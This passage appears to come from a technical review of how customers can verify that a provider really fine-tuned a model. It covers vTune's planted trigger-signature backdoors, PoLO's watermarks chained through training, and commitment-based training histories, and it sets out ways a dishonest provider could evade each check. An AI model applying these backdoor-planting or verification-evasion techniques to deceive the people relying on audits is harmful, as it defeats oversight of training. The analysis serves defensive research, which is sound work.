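Entropy here measures how hard the signature is to guess. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the probability of a phrase is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A signature of ten tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, therefore has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰. A longer signature is harder to guess but easier to notice in the data. The trigger also needs some length because, in preliminary trials, models had trouble learning short triggers made of ordinary English.

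The phrases are meant to blend in with the subject. For a set of cooking recipes, the second model produced "Intricate flavorfulness and nice textures are concerted" and "To create this signature dessert, combine rich oils". A marked recipe record would have one such phrase after the request and another before the recipe. The added records increase the provider's training work by roughly 1% or less.

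### Ten queries, one signature

Under the null hypothesis, the provider didn't train on the customer's data. Let *n* be the number of queries, *k* the number of matches required, *F* the number observed, and *p* the chance that an untrained model produces the signature on one query. If the queries are independent, *F* follows a binomial distribution:

P(*F* ≥ *k*) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, with *i* running from *k* to *n*.

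C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* queries out of *n*. With ten queries, a threshold of five matches and *p* of 1 in 100,000, the first term is 252 × (10⁻⁵)⁵, or about 2.5 × 10⁻²³, and the remaining terms are too small to matter.

But matches on different queries aren't independent, because all the marked records share one signature. A provider that skipped the training could guess a phrase and have a small program put it in front of every answer. All ten queries would match if the guess was right and none would otherwise, so the chance of passing is 10⁻⁵, about 400 quadrillion times the binomial figure. The provider could double its chance by trying one phrase on five queries and another on the other five, since five matches are enough. Adding queries doesn't prevent this kind of guessing.

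Zhang and colleagues nearly make this point in an appendix, where they write that requiring more matches lowers the probability of a false pass when the matches are "not fully dependent". Their published p-values avoid the problem because they estimate the probability of the single most likely signature, not a binomial tail. That is the right quantity for a provider with one guess. It also explains why the p-values reported for two of OpenAI's models are identical to those reported for much smaller open models trained on the same kind of data. The p-value measures how guessable the phrase is, so it would be the same whether six queries matched or ten.

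The estimate is based on a sample of 1,600 phrases from the generating model, and the sample could have missed a phrase much more likely than any it contains. A phrase with a probability of one in a million, for example, would appear in such a sample only 0.16% of the time. To exploit a missed phrase, the provider would need to know which model and prompt the customer had used.

Since guesses succeed or fail together, a customer worried only about guessing gains little from demanding five matches instead of one. To make the extra matches count, the customer could use ten different trigger-signature pairs and query each once. A provider would then have to guess five separate phrases, and the binomial figure of 2.5 × 10⁻²³ would be roughly right.

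*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2025) avoids the independence assumption. The data owner receives *K* random marks, plants one chosen at random, and keeps the others unused. At the audit, the owner scores all *K* marks against the model and accepts that the model trained on the data only if the planted mark ranks among the top *k*. If the model never saw the data, the planted mark is no more likely to rank highly than the others, so the audit wrongly accepts with probability at most *k*/*K*. With 100 marks and first place required, that is 1%. This is a much weaker guarantee than 10⁻⁴⁰, but it rests only on the random choice of the mark, which the owner controls. Committing to the chosen mark in advance stops the owner from switching to a high-ranking one after seeing the scores.

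This method marks documents with sequences of invisible Unicode characters, placed between words so that the visible text doesn't change. One part of each sequence is a cue and the other is a reply. The audit prompts contain only the cue, and the owner counts how often the model continues with the reply. In tests on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, the method detected 96.7% of the marked collections with no false positives. When only 40 documents were marked, 4% of the collection, the model still produced the reply for more than 28% of them.

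The paper suggests fine-tuning services as a possible use, but it assumes a cooperative provider and leaves forgery and deliberate removal out of scope. This seriously limits the method's use to the firm, because a program can easily find characters that are invisible to readers. A provider that wanted to cheat could pick out the marked documents in seconds and train only on those.

### What vTune achieved

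Zhang and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune two open models, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B, on seven datasets. The activation rate is the share of marked questions that trigger the signature.

| Dataset | Records | Marked records | Chance of guessing the signature | Gemma 2B: activation after first and fifth epoch | Llama 2 7B: activation after first and fifth epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RecipeNLG (recipes) | 10,000 | 50 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 64%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
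| MathInstruct (mathematics) | 10,000 | 50 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴² | 0%, 86% | 98%, 98% |
| ShareGPT (conversations) | 15,000 | 470 | 6.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 96%, 99% | 100%, 100% |
| SQuAD (questions on Wikipedia passages) | 87,400 | 437 | 6.1 × 10⁻³⁹ | 12%, 88% | 100%, 99% |
| XLSum (summaries of Japanese news) | 7,200 | 36 | 9.9 × 10⁻³⁴ | 0%, 61% | 0%, 36% |
| MedQA (medical questions) | 10,200 | 51 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴⁰ | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
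| CodeFeedback (programming) | 10,050 | 50 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 0%, 92% | 0%, 60% |

In the main results, Gemma's final rate on MathInstruct is slightly higher, at 93%. Usually under 1% of the records are marked, but ShareGPT's 470 marked records make up about 3%. Before fine-tuning, both models gave every signature a probability so small that the computer rounded it to zero.

Marking did little harm to the models. Zhang and colleagues compared marked and unmarked training on a standard test for each dataset and found small differences in both directions. With the marks, Llama did somewhat worse on XLSum and Gemma did better. They attributed these differences to ordinary variation between runs. No signature appeared across 100 questions without the trigger. When the trigger was present, the model gave the signature and then answered the question normally.

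Zhang and colleagues also tested vTune through OpenAI's fine-tuning interface, without access to the models' weights. They had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo each fine-tuned for three epochs on 1,500 recipe records and, separately, on 1,500 mathematics records. The models produced the signature for every marked question tested. Zhang and colleagues conclude that OpenAI performs the fine-tuning as stated, which is more than the signatures can show. The models' scores on ordinary test questions were also close to those from training without marks. Together, these results make it hard to believe that OpenAI skipped the fine-tuning, but they don't show whether it ran for three epochs or two.

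### Finding the marked records

A provider that can find the marked records does not need to guess. It could train on those alone, with half a per cent of the computation. It could even skip training and write a filter that adds the signature whenever a question ends with the trigger. The test's usefulness therefore depends on how hard the marks are to find, and Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of finding them.

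In the first, they gave the training data to GPT-4o and asked it to look for unusual or repeated patterns that might be a backdoor. It found the phrases, but not reliably, when ten of 100 mathematics records were marked. It missed them when only five of the 100 were marked, and in every larger set they tried. It could identify the phrases when they showed it only marked records. These results come from one 2024 model and one way of prompting it. A provider could use a stronger model or show it small batches, and some of the phrases look odd even to a casual reader, such as "Let the vast conspiracy theories that enthraller habitual listeners within".

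The other method needs no language model. Since the trigger always ends the question and the signature always starts the answer, a provider can count which phrases recur in those places and keep the records that contain the most frequent ones. Zhang and colleagues calculated that with three-word phrases, the provider would have to keep almost the whole dataset before reaching a marked record, because ordinary phrases repeat too. With ten-word phrases, the share was 49% for MedQA, 32% for CodeFeedback and 21% for MathInstruct, but only 0.5% for RecipeNLG and SQuAD.

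The last figure is about the size of the marked set, so on those two datasets the marked records were at the top of the list. Zhang and colleagues judge the attack unreliable because the provider doesn't know how long the phrases are, and say it requires a lot of computation for the same reason. But counting phrases in 100,000 records is much faster than training a model, and the provider can try several lengths. If it kept the top 1% of records at each of five lengths, it would train on at most 5% of the data, and on RecipeNLG and SQuAD that would probably include the marked records. It could also look for a question ending and an answer opening that often occur together, since such pairs should be rarer in natural data than either phrase alone.

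A customer could make this harder by rewording the trigger from record to record or moving it within the question. It would take experiments to find out whether models learn such a mark as easily. Using ten pairs of phrases instead of one would also help, because each phrase would recur a tenth as often.

### A provider that trains on 30% of the records

Suppose the provider cannot tell which records are marked. The firm's 100,000 records include 500 marked ones, and the provider trains on a random 30,000 to save money. Those 30,000 will include about 150 marked records, give or take ten or so, and the chance of fewer than 100 is below one in a million. The question is whether training on that many marked records is enough to pass the test.

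Zhang and colleagues analyse this attack by counting the marked records that end up in the subset. In their analysis, the provider passes only if the subset includes the required share of marked records. If a query works only when the provider trained on that record, each of the firm's ten queries succeeds with probability 0.3, and the provider gets at least five matches about 15% of the time. For a set of 10,000 records with 50 marked and half of the marks required, they calculate that a provider would need to train on about 35% of the data for a 1% chance of passing and 51% for an even chance.

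Those figures depend heavily on requiring half of the marks to activate. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues required only 10%. With that threshold, the same formula gives a provider that trained on a random tenth of those 10,000 records about a 57% chance of passing.

The larger problem is that the model can learn the link between trigger and signature from only some of the marked records, then apply it to questions it never trained on. On the four datasets where Sommer and colleagues kept some of each user's records out of training, the backdoor in their classifiers worked on those unseen records between 95.6% and almost 100% of the time. If a fine-tuned language model behaves similarly, 150 marked records are plenty to teach it the link, and the provider passes nearly every time.

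The provider could skip far more. In a separate trial with Gemma 2B on recipes, Zhang and colleagues varied the number of marked records in sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. One or two marked records never produced the signature, but five always did, given enough epochs. A random 1,000 of the firm's records would contain five marked ones on average, and five in 1,000 was one of the combinations that worked. A random 2,000 would contain at least five about 97% of the time. Even if the provider trained on those 2,000 records five times, it would do only a tenth of the work.

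*Trusting What You Cannot See* describes vTune as catching only providers that skip fine-tuning and return the base model. With 500 marked records this is nearly right, although the test would also catch a provider that trained on somebody else's data. The firm can make the test stricter by planting fewer copies of more marks. Suppose it uses ten pairs of trigger and signature with six records each, and a model needs five of the six to learn a pair. A provider that trains on a random 30% of the data has a 1.1% chance of keeping at least five records of a given pair. Its chance of learning five or more of the ten pairs is about 4 in 100 million, whereas an honest provider would learn them all.

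This arithmetic depends on how many marked records a model must train on before the mark can be detected, and nobody has established that number. Zhang and colleagues tested two and five marked records, but not three or four. If three were enough, the cheating provider's chance would rise to about 8.5%. If six were too few for the firm's data, the honest provider would fail. On XLSum, Llama reached only 36% activation with 36 marked records. To find the right number, the firm would have to train a similar model on similar data, which is the work it wanted to avoid.

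A provider can also save money by stopping training early. On five of the seven datasets, Llama's activation rate had reached at least 98% after the first of five epochs, so a provider paid for five could have stopped there and passed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that vTune can't confirm the number of training iterations. It also can't show whether the provider updated all the weights, as the customer may have paid for, or used only the cheaper LoRA.

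Settling such points requires evidence about the training process. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), an unrelated scheme despite its title, uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that a declared training program and a committed dataset produced the model. It covers LoRA, and each training step takes 17 to 31 seconds to prove, so proving the firm's 1,000 steps would take about five to nine hours.

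### When honest training fails the test

Of the 14 honest runs in the table, five showed no activation after one epoch. SQuAD is the closest match to the firm's job, with 87,400 records, 437 of them marked. After one epoch, Llama gave the signature for every marked question and Gemma for only 12%. Under a rule requiring five matches in ten queries, the provider that trained Gemma would have failed more than 99% of the time, even though it had done everything a one-epoch contract required. More training doesn't always solve this problem. Llama's final rate on XLSum was 36%, and at that rate an honest provider would fail the same rule about 73% of the time.

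A lower threshold helps. If the firm requires only one match in ten, the provider with the 36% rate passes almost 99% of the time, and the chance of a lucky guess stays negligible as long as the signature is as improbable as Zhang and colleagues estimate. They recommend a higher threshold as extra protection against dishonest providers, but it gives that protection only if a provider that trains on less data also gets fewer matches, which is doubtful when every record carries the same mark.

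An honest provider may also remove the marks accidentally. Many pipelines drop duplicates and text that looks like junk, and a marked record is a near copy of another record with a strange phrase attached. Li, Eichler and colleagues found that their invisible marks survived six standard cleaning pipelines. A customer using visible phrases would need to run a similar test or get the provider to agree not to filter the data.

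A failed test is therefore a reason to investigate further before accusing the provider. The firm can send more marked questions, since a 12% match rate is easy to miss in ten queries but gives about 12 matches in 100, which an untrained model would not produce. It can also test both the base model and the new one on ordinary held-out questions. If the new model answers them much better, the provider trained it on something relevant, even if the signature never appears.

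## Watermarks chained through training as evidence of effort

vTune can't show whether a provider trained for one epoch or five, because a model may learn the whole mark early in the run. A stricter customer could ask for a new mark every few epochs, and make each one depend on the weights that the previous stretch of training produced. The provider could not then prepare the marks in advance, or add a single mark at the end and present it as a record of the whole run. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PoLO*, developed this idea in a paper first posted in May 2025 and later revised.

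The name PoLO combines proof-of-learning with proof-of-ownership. Deng and colleagues focus on marketplaces where a seller must show both that it trained a model and that it owns it, though they also mention outsourced training. Deng (2026) is more explicit about outsourcing in *Training-Verifiable and Ownership-Protected Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Technology Sydney: a customer should be able to verify that a provider did the promised training without repeating it. The thesis lists the PoLO paper as submitted to a security conference, not yet published there.

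### How PoLO builds the chain

PoLO writes its marks directly into the weights, so nobody needs trigger phrases or marked records. It divides training into shards. A shard is however much training it takes to get one mark into the weights, which was between one and about three epochs in the main experiments. The provider proceeds as follows:

1. It receives a nonce from the verifier, a secret random number for this job only.
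2. It hashes the current weights together with the shard number, the nonce and its own identity.
3. From the hash, it derives a mark (a string of bits), a key for writing and reading the bits, and a list of the weights that will carry them.
4. It trains on its records as usual, but with an extra term in the loss that pushes the chosen weights towards values that encode the mark.
5. It makes a final small adjustment to the chosen weights, and checks how many bits now read correctly.
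6. When at least 99% do, it adds random noise to some of the other weights and saves the checkpoint, which completes the shard. It then returns to step 2 with the new checkpoint.

For shard *x*, the hash is

*H*ₓ₋₁ = Hash(*W*ₓ₋₁, *x*, *μ*, *id*),

where *W*ₓ₋₁ is the checkpoint from the previous shard, *μ* the nonce and *id* the provider's identity. Training starts from *W*ₓ₋₁ and minimises

(task loss) + *λ* × (mark loss).

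The number *λ* sets how strongly the mark competes with the task. Deng and colleagues used 0.01 throughout. The match rate is

*η* = 1 − (number of wrong bits)/*n*,

where *n* is the length of the mark. A model that has never carried the mark should score about 50%, since each bit is right half the time by luck. Without the mark loss, the rate stayed near 50% during training. Without the final adjustment, each shard took two to four times as many epochs.

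The noise in step 6 is meant to protect the training data from anyone who sees the checkpoints. When Deng and colleagues tried to reconstruct training images from a CIFAR-10 model's weights, the similarity to the originals fell from 0.49 without noise to 0.06 with the most noise, on a scale where 1 is a perfect copy.

To check shard *x*, the verifier asks for the checkpoints *W*ₓ₋₁ and *W*ₓ. It tests the accuracy of *W*ₓ on a public test set and rejects the proof if the score is too low. It then hashes *W*ₓ₋₁ to get the expected watermark bits and their positions, reads the bits at those positions in *W*ₓ, and accepts if at least 70% match. It can repeat this for earlier shards until it is satisfied. The verifier never runs a training step or sees a training record, but it sees the weights. For a model with 8 billion weights at 16 bits each, each challenge requires sending 32 gigabytes for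 both checkpoints.

When a model is sold, the seller can add one more short shard with the buyer's identity in the hash. A customer who outsources training could get its own watermark in the same way.

### A chain of three shards

A toy model with six weights shows how the links work. Each mark has four bits, and a positive weight stands for 1 and a negative weight for 0. The positions and bits in the table are invented rather than computed with a hash, and the example omits the key and the noise.

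| Checkpoint | Weights | Positions and bits from the previous checkpoint's hash | Matches before and after the shard |
|---|---|---|---|
| *W*₀ | 0.5, −0.2, 0.3, −0.1, 0.4, −0.3 | none | none |
| *W*₁ | 0.6, 0.1, 0.2, −0.2, 0.3, −0.2 | positions 1, 2, 4, 6; bits 1, 1, 0, 0 | 3 of 4, then 4 of 4 |
| *W*₂ | 0.6, −0.1, 0.2, −0.1, 0.4, 0.1 | positions 2, 3, 5, 6; bits 0, 1, 1, 1 | 2 of 4, then 4 of 4 |
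| *W*₃ | 0.7, −0.2, −0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 | positions 1, 3, 4, 5; bits 1, 0, 1, 1 | 2 of 4, then 4 of 4 |

In the first shard, the second weight must become positive, so it moves from −0.2 to 0.1 while the other weights change to fit the task. The requirement for the second shard happens to be that the same weight is negative again, so part of the first mark disappears from the model. The final model only has to carry the last mark in full, and the verifier looks for earlier marks in earlier checkpoints.

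Suppose the provider finishes and then changes the third weight of *W*₁ from 0.2 to 0.3. The hash of *W*₁ is completely different and might require bits 0, 0, 1, 1 at positions 1, 2, 4 and 5. *W*₂ has 1, 0, 0, 1 there, which matches two of the four, the number expected by chance. The provider would have to remake *W*₂, and since that changes the hash of *W*₂, it would have to remake *W*₃ as well.

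A wrong chain would often pass by luck with four bits, but the real marks have 512 to 2,048. If every bit of an unrelated model is an independent coin toss, even a 512-bit mark reaches the 70% threshold only about 2 times in 10²⁰.

### What it costs to check a chain

Deng and colleagues trained seven kinds of image and text classifier, using three existing methods of writing marks into weights (RIGA, EDNN and FedIPR) and three mark lengths. For each classifier and dataset, accuracy varied by no more than about 1.6 percentage points across the nine combinations of method and length. The table gives the results for 2,048-bit marks written with RIGA. The shard rate is the number of completed shards divided by the number of epochs.

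| Classifier and dataset | Accuracy | Shard rate | Training with marks | Checking the chain | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 37% | 991 s | 83 s | 892 s |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 91.9% | 38% | 1,619 s | 76 s | 1,531 s |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 74.8% | 39% | 1,708 s | 83 s | 1,613 s |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 72.8% | 36% | 9,358 s | 211 s | 9,133 s |
| VGG16, TinyImageNet | 73.0% | 75% | 25,052 s | 342 s | 24,693 s |
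| ResNet34, TinyImageNet | 72.5% | 73% | 7,332 s | 135 s | 7,181 s |
| TextCNN, AG News | 91.0% | 44% | 1,070 s | 45 s | 1,011 s |
| MiniBert, AG News | 91.9% | 64% | 2,573 s | 56 s | 2,496 s |

The paper gives inconsistent figures for these savings. The abstract says verification takes 1.5% to 10% as much computation as traditional methods. The discussion of the results gives 1.3% to under 12% of the time needed to train and generate the proof, and then 1.3% to 1.8%. The abstract's range is about right for 2,048-bit marks, where checking the chain took between 1.4% and 9.3% as long as replay. The 1.3% to 1.8% range roughly fits VGG16 but not the smaller models. Across all three mark lengths, checking took between 1.4% and 19.5% as long as training with marks.

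The 19.5% comes from AlexNet with 512-bit marks. Shorter marks are quicker to embed, so the same run produces more shards and the verifier has more checkpoints to test. AlexNet's shard rate rose from 37% with 2,048-bit marks to 88% with 512-bit marks, and the time to check the chain rose from 83 seconds to 194. If AlexNet trained for about 110 epochs, as ResNet18 did in a similar test, both checking times come to about two seconds per shard.

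The comparison with replay overstates PoLO's advantage. In the table, replay takes 90% to 99% as long as training with marks, so the baseline repeats essentially every step. Proof-of-learning, as Jia and colleagues designed it, replays only the largest updates in each epoch. A verifier that replayed a tenth of AlexNet's run would need about 97 seconds, close to the 83 seconds for checking the chain. On VGG16, checking the chain would still be much faster, at 342 seconds against about 2,500. It has no such advantage over the memorisation tests of Choi and colleagues, which take a calculated 1.3% of the training compute.

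Checking only a sample of shards would also reduce the computation needed to verify a PoLO chain. Deng and colleagues suggest that the number of challenges need only grow with the logarithm of the number of shards. That may be enough if most of the chain is false, but if a provider faked only two of 40 shards, a verifier that checked six at random would miss both about 72% of the time.

### How much training a shard represents

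PoLO counts shards as units of effort, and Deng and colleagues propose paying providers partly by the number of valid shards. This works only if embedding a mark takes real training. They argue that it does, because the match rate takes many training steps to reach 99%, and editing the weights to raise it faster would ruin the model's accuracy.

The amount of training in a shard varies a lot, even when the provider is honest. When Deng and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 at a learning rate of 0.01, the run produced 44 shards in 120 epochs. At a rate of 0.2, it produced 79 shards in 101 epochs, and accuracy was about 92% both times. A provider paid by the shard would have earned 80% more for 16% less training. Deng and colleagues expect the accuracy requirement to discourage high learning rates. A higher rate did lower accuracy on the text classifier TextCNN, from 90.5% to 88.5%, but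 not on ResNet18.

The marks take very little computation. According to the paper, they added between 16 and 36 seconds to each run, or at most about 3%. On VGG16, they added 20 seconds to a run of almost seven hours. This small overhead benefits an honest provider, but it also means that nearly all the effort in a shard is ordinary training done alongside the marking. A provider that could do the marking without the ordinary training would avoid almost all of the work.

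The form of the mark loss suggests that this may be possible. In the version for language models, the provider assigns each chosen weight a small positive or negative target, depending on the bit, and the mark loss is the average squared distance between the weights and their targets. The calculation uses no training records. A provider can quickly reduce this loss to zero by setting each weight equal to its target. Doing so without damaging the model is harder, and the paper's forgery experiments provide evidence on that.

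### Two forgeries by an outsider

Deng and colleagues tested two attacks by someone who has obtained all the checkpoints but doesn't know the keys or positions of the original marks. To claim the model, the attacker has to add new marks to the checkpoints and make the original marks unreadable.

In the more thorough attack, the attacker also has training data. It fine-tunes all the checkpoints' weights at a tenth of the original learning rate, with a loss term for its own marks. This took between 1.03 and 4.5 times as long as honest training with marks. The abstract rounds this range to 1.1 to 4 times, and the results section rounds it to "up to 5×". For VGG16 with 2,048-bit marks, Deng and colleagues put the cost of the attack at $20.22, compared with $4.43 for the honest run.

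These ratios depend on how long Deng and colleagues chose to run the attack. They used five rounds of fine-tuning for 2,048-bit marks and three for 1,024-bit ones, "to balance cost and impact". With the longer marks, all eight attacks took at least 1.4 times as much computation as the honest run. With the shorter marks, the attack took at most 13% more computation than honest training on four of the eight models, including 4% more on WideResNet. A slightly more efficient attack on these models would have taken less computation than honest training. The experiments measure these particular attacks but don't rule out more efficient ones.

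The original marks also survived less well than the abstract suggests. It reports that the original proof keeps over 90% detection accuracy after attacks, but after the thorough attack, the match rate of the original marks ranged from 63.5% to 98.5% and exceeded 90% in only seven of 24 configurations. In four configurations it fell below the 70% acceptance threshold, so the original owner's mark would no longer pass on the attacked model. The attacker's own marks typically scored above 95%. In most cases, then, both parties' marks would pass, and a marketplace would need other evidence, such as the registration date, to decide between them.

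In the faster attack, the attacker has no training data and overwrites some of the weights in each checkpoint with values that encode its own mark. This took 1% to 6% as long as honest training. The abstract's figure holds for this attack, in which the original marks stayed above 91%. But with 2,048-bit marks, AlexNet's accuracy fell from 89% to 48% and VGG16's from 73% to 43%. ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 lost the least, falling from 92% to 80%. Deng and colleagues leave the accuracy threshold to the verifier, and any sensible threshold would reject most of these models.

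This is the main evidence that overwriting weights cannot replace training. It applies to an attacker who overwrites weights crudely and has no data to repair the damage.

### What the security game leaves out

Deng and colleagues also define security as a game. A challenger trains a model with PoLO and gives the adversary all the checkpoints. The adversary must produce a pair of neighbouring checkpoints for some shard, and wins if three conditions hold:

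- the verifier accepts the pair;
- producing it cost less than honestly training that shard;
- the pair differs from the honest one.

They call the scheme economically unforgeable if no adversary with limited computing time has more than a negligible probability of winning. They argue that, because of the hash function, an adversary must either have the genuine checkpoint, which they say gives it no cost advantage, or rebuild the chain from the start.

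An adversary can easily win the game as literally defined by copying an honest pair and slightly changing one weight in the later checkpoint. The expected mark comes from the earlier checkpoint, so it stays the same, and one altered weight hardly affects the match rate or the accuracy. The resulting pair is new and passes, but takes almost no computation to produce. This does little harm in a marketplace, because the hash includes the original owner's identity and the copy would still count as the owner's. But it shows that the definition doesn't capture what the scheme is supposed to prevent. A better definition would require the adversary to produce a proof under a different identity, or to claim more training than it did.

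The adversary in the game is also the wrong one for outsourced training. It is an outsider who steals checkpoints and does not know the nonce, whereas a dishonest provider must know the nonce to compute every hash. Deng and colleagues do consider a self-interested provider, but they assume that it may exaggerate its workload but will not compromise the training or the embedding of the marks, which would leave a customer little to verify.

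Deng and colleagues also disregard any attack that costs at least as much as honest training, because they assume a rational attacker would not bother. Their guarantee therefore does not cover a provider that plants a backdoor, since it could do all the agreed training and still build a valid chain.

They also assume that marketplaces refuse to list a model without a valid mark, so a thief gains nothing by stripping a mark without adding another. They exclude grey markets, public model hubs, private sharing and models offered only through an interface. In support, they cite US copyright takedown rules and the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act, but neither requires a mark in a model's weights. The assumption is irrelevant to a firm that ordered a fine-tuned model, because its provider already has a buyer and doesn't need to list anything.

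### A provider that already has a trained model

The way to claim a long training run with the least computation is to start with a model that somebody has already trained. Deng and colleagues did not test this experimentally, so the argument here is based on analyzing their published algorithms.

Suppose a customer orders an image classifier trained from scratch, and the provider has a suitable one left over from another job. The provider takes the finished model as *W*₀ and hashes it with the customer's nonce to derive the first mark. It embeds the mark with a little training, saves *W*₁, and repeats the process for as many shards as it wants to claim. Every checkpoint has the right mark and high accuracy. PoLO's verification algorithm doesn't test whether *W*₀ is untrained, and the checkpoints listed as the proof don't include *W*₀.

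The nonce prevents the provider from building the chain before the customer places the order. It can't show when the training took place, because a new chain can start from an old model.

Demanding *W*₀ and testing whether its weights look random, as proof-of-learning does, would not fix this on its own. The provider can generate a random *W*₀ that passes, derive the first mark from it, and embed that mark in the finished model, which it submits as *W*₁. The verifier checks that *W*₁ is accurate and contains the mark derived from *W*₀, but not whether training could lead from *W*₀ to *W*₁. In the toy chain, *W*₁ could be any six numbers with the right signs at positions 1, 2, 4 and 6.

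The chained hashes don't prevent this either, because a provider that cheats from the beginning can derive each new mark from the checkpoint it has just made up. The hashes make it laborious to alter a checkpoint after the chain is complete, since every later checkpoint must change too.

How much computation the provider saves depends on how little it needs to embed each mark in a trained model. A mark is accepted if 70% of its bits match, although honest providers train until 99% do. With 2,048 bits, about 1,024 match by chance and 1,434 are enough, so a cheating provider has to correct about 410. This changes the model much less than overwriting a whole mark, and the provider, unlike the outsider in the experiments, has data to repair any damage. The experiments with crude overwriting suggest that some repair would be necessary. An experiment could measure how much by having a provider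 with the keys make the smallest changes it can and then retrain the model briefly.

Several further checks would make this kind of cheating harder:

- **Distance between checkpoints.** A jump from random weights to a finished model is far larger than any honest shard should produce. The verifier can measure it almost for free, since it already has both checkpoints. The provider could respond by inventing intermediate checkpoints, though each would also have to meet whatever accuracy the verifier expects at that stage.
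- **Accuracy from shard to shard.** In an honest run from scratch, accuracy starts low and rises. PoLO only sets a minimum, so a verifier would have to add a rule against early checkpoints that are suspiciously good.
- **Hashes sent during training.** If the provider must send the hash of each checkpoint as it finishes the shard, it can't assemble the chain on the last day. It could still sit idle and send invented hashes on schedule.
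- **Replay of a few shards.** Retraining from one checkpoint to the next tests directly whether training connects them. It also brings back the need for the data, comparable hardware and a tolerance for rounding, which PoLO was designed to avoid.

In fine-tuning, an honest provider also starts from a trained model. The verifier can confirm the starting point by comparing the hash of *W*₀ with that of the published base model, but must still determine whether the provider did anything other than embed marks. A provider that ignored the firm's 100,000 records and adjusted only the chosen weights would still produce a valid chain. That provider would fail the accuracy test only if the test included questions the base model couldn't already answer, so the firm would do better to write its own test from records it had held back.

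### Which data, and how large a model

Even a chain that reflects real training isn't tied to particular records, because the hash covers only the weights, the shard number, the nonce and the provider's identity. Deng and colleagues present leaving out the training data as a gain in privacy, and it is one for a seller with confidential data. But the firm already has the data and wants to know whether the provider used it.

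If the provider trained on only 10,000 of the 100,000 records, it could run ten times as many epochs with the same amount of computation. The resulting chain would represent the full amount of work, but on the wrong data. The chain wouldn't reveal extra records or a poisoned batch either. Adding vTune's marks to the data would help only a little, since a model can learn them from a few records.

The evidence for language models comes from a short appendix. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned three pretrained models, DialoGPT-medium (345 million weights), GPT-Neo (1.3 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), on about 1,000 text samples for roughly eight epochs each. They used a laptop and put the marks in the small set of weights that LoRA adds. On Llama 3.1, training took 77 minutes without marks, 81 with 512-bit marks and 85 with 1,024-bit marks. Checking the chain took under a minute, compared with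 77 minutes for replay.

For the other two models, the appendix's table and text disagree. The table lists 0.04 minutes to check DialoGPT's chain and 2.17 minutes to replay the training, while the text lists 0.26 to 0.28 minutes for checking and 14.56 minutes for replay. The GPT-Neo figures differ by a factor of at least about six for replay and over ten for checking. Both sets of figures show a large saving, but neither is precise enough to calculate a budget.

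These trials show that a provider can write PoLO's marks into a large model during fine-tuning. They are much weaker evidence of security, because a shard rate of 37.5% over eight epochs gives only three shards, a very short chain, and Deng and colleagues ran their forgery attacks only on the classifiers. The appendix also confirms part of the previous argument, since all three chains began with a model that somebody else had trained using far more computation. A verifier who saw only the chain and a good test score could not tell how little the fine-tuning had contributed compared with the original training.

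Deng extends the idea in the thesis to split learning, in which several parties each train a different part of one model. The parties chain their watermarks through training so that each can show its share of the work.

### Committing to the history without changing the model

A provider can create a tamper-evident training history without embedding anything in the model's weights. It only has to commit to each checkpoint, for instance by publishing its hash, and later reveal the checkpoint to anyone who wants to check it. This avoids the question of how hard a watermark is to embed. Two schemes by the same four researchers develop this approach.

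Xie, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Linear Tree Commitment-based Ownership Protection for Distributed Machine Learning*, consider a model owner who divides training among many workers. Each worker commits to its list of weights with a single short value and can prove what any one weight was without revealing the rest. The proofs form a tree with a weight at each leaf. When a weight changes, the worker updates only a small part of each proof instead of committing to the whole list again.

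The paper's watermark is in the proof, not in the model. The worker combines every part of the proof with a secret key, and the verifier checks it with the matching public key. Someone who copies the proof can't replace the original worker's key with another. With 64 proofs to combine and a tree five levels deep, committing took 5.5 seconds, compared with 138 seconds for a scheme based on general-purpose cryptographic proofs. Verification was slower, at 0.06 seconds compared with 0.003.

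The security guarantee is that a worker can't open the same commitment to two different values for one weight. This establishes what the worker submitted and, with a dated public ledger, when they submitted it, but not how they obtained it. A worker could commit to random numbers and still open the commitment correctly, so Xie, Yu and colleagues overstate the guarantee when they describe it as ensuring that workers carried out the training completely and correctly.

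Xie, Gai and colleagues (2024), in *A2-DIDM*, add tests of whether the history looks like training. The provider commits to its checkpoints and uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that they meet three conditions:

- The initial weights look like independent random draws from the expected distribution.
- The initial weights are closer to the final ones than a fresh random start would be, by at least five standard deviations. An unrelated random start would pass about once in 10 million attempts.
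- No checkpoint differs from the previous one by more than a set amount.

These conditions target the shortcut that PoLO leaves open. A finished model presented as *W*₀ should fail the randomness test. A random *W*₀ with no connection to the final model should fail the distance test, and a sudden jump from one to the other should exceed the limit on changes. Xie and colleagues also consider a forger who starts with a finished model, gradually degrades it by training on wrong labels while pulling it towards random weights, and presents the checkpoints in reverse order.

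The conditions describe typical features of training, and the proof doesn't cover the training steps, so a forger who found a sequence with the right features would pass without having done the work. The conditions also don't cover the data, so they wouldn't help the firm discover which records the provider used. And they would reject honest fine-tuning, because it starts from trained weights, not random ones. A version for fine-tuning would have to replace the randomness test with a comparison against the published base model.

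Proving time is a more immediate obstacle. Xie and colleagues timed the commitment proofs on lists of up to 256 weights. For 256 weights, the prover needed 109 seconds on a single thread, while the verifier needed 0.003 seconds. The prover's time grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights, at about 0.43 seconds per weight. At that rate, one checkpoint of a model with 10 million weights would take about 49 days to prove, and one checkpoint of a model with 8 billion would take more than a century. Parallel hardware would shorten this, but on its own it would have to cut the time many thousandfold before the method could handle the firm's model.

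## Marks that reveal changes to a delivered model

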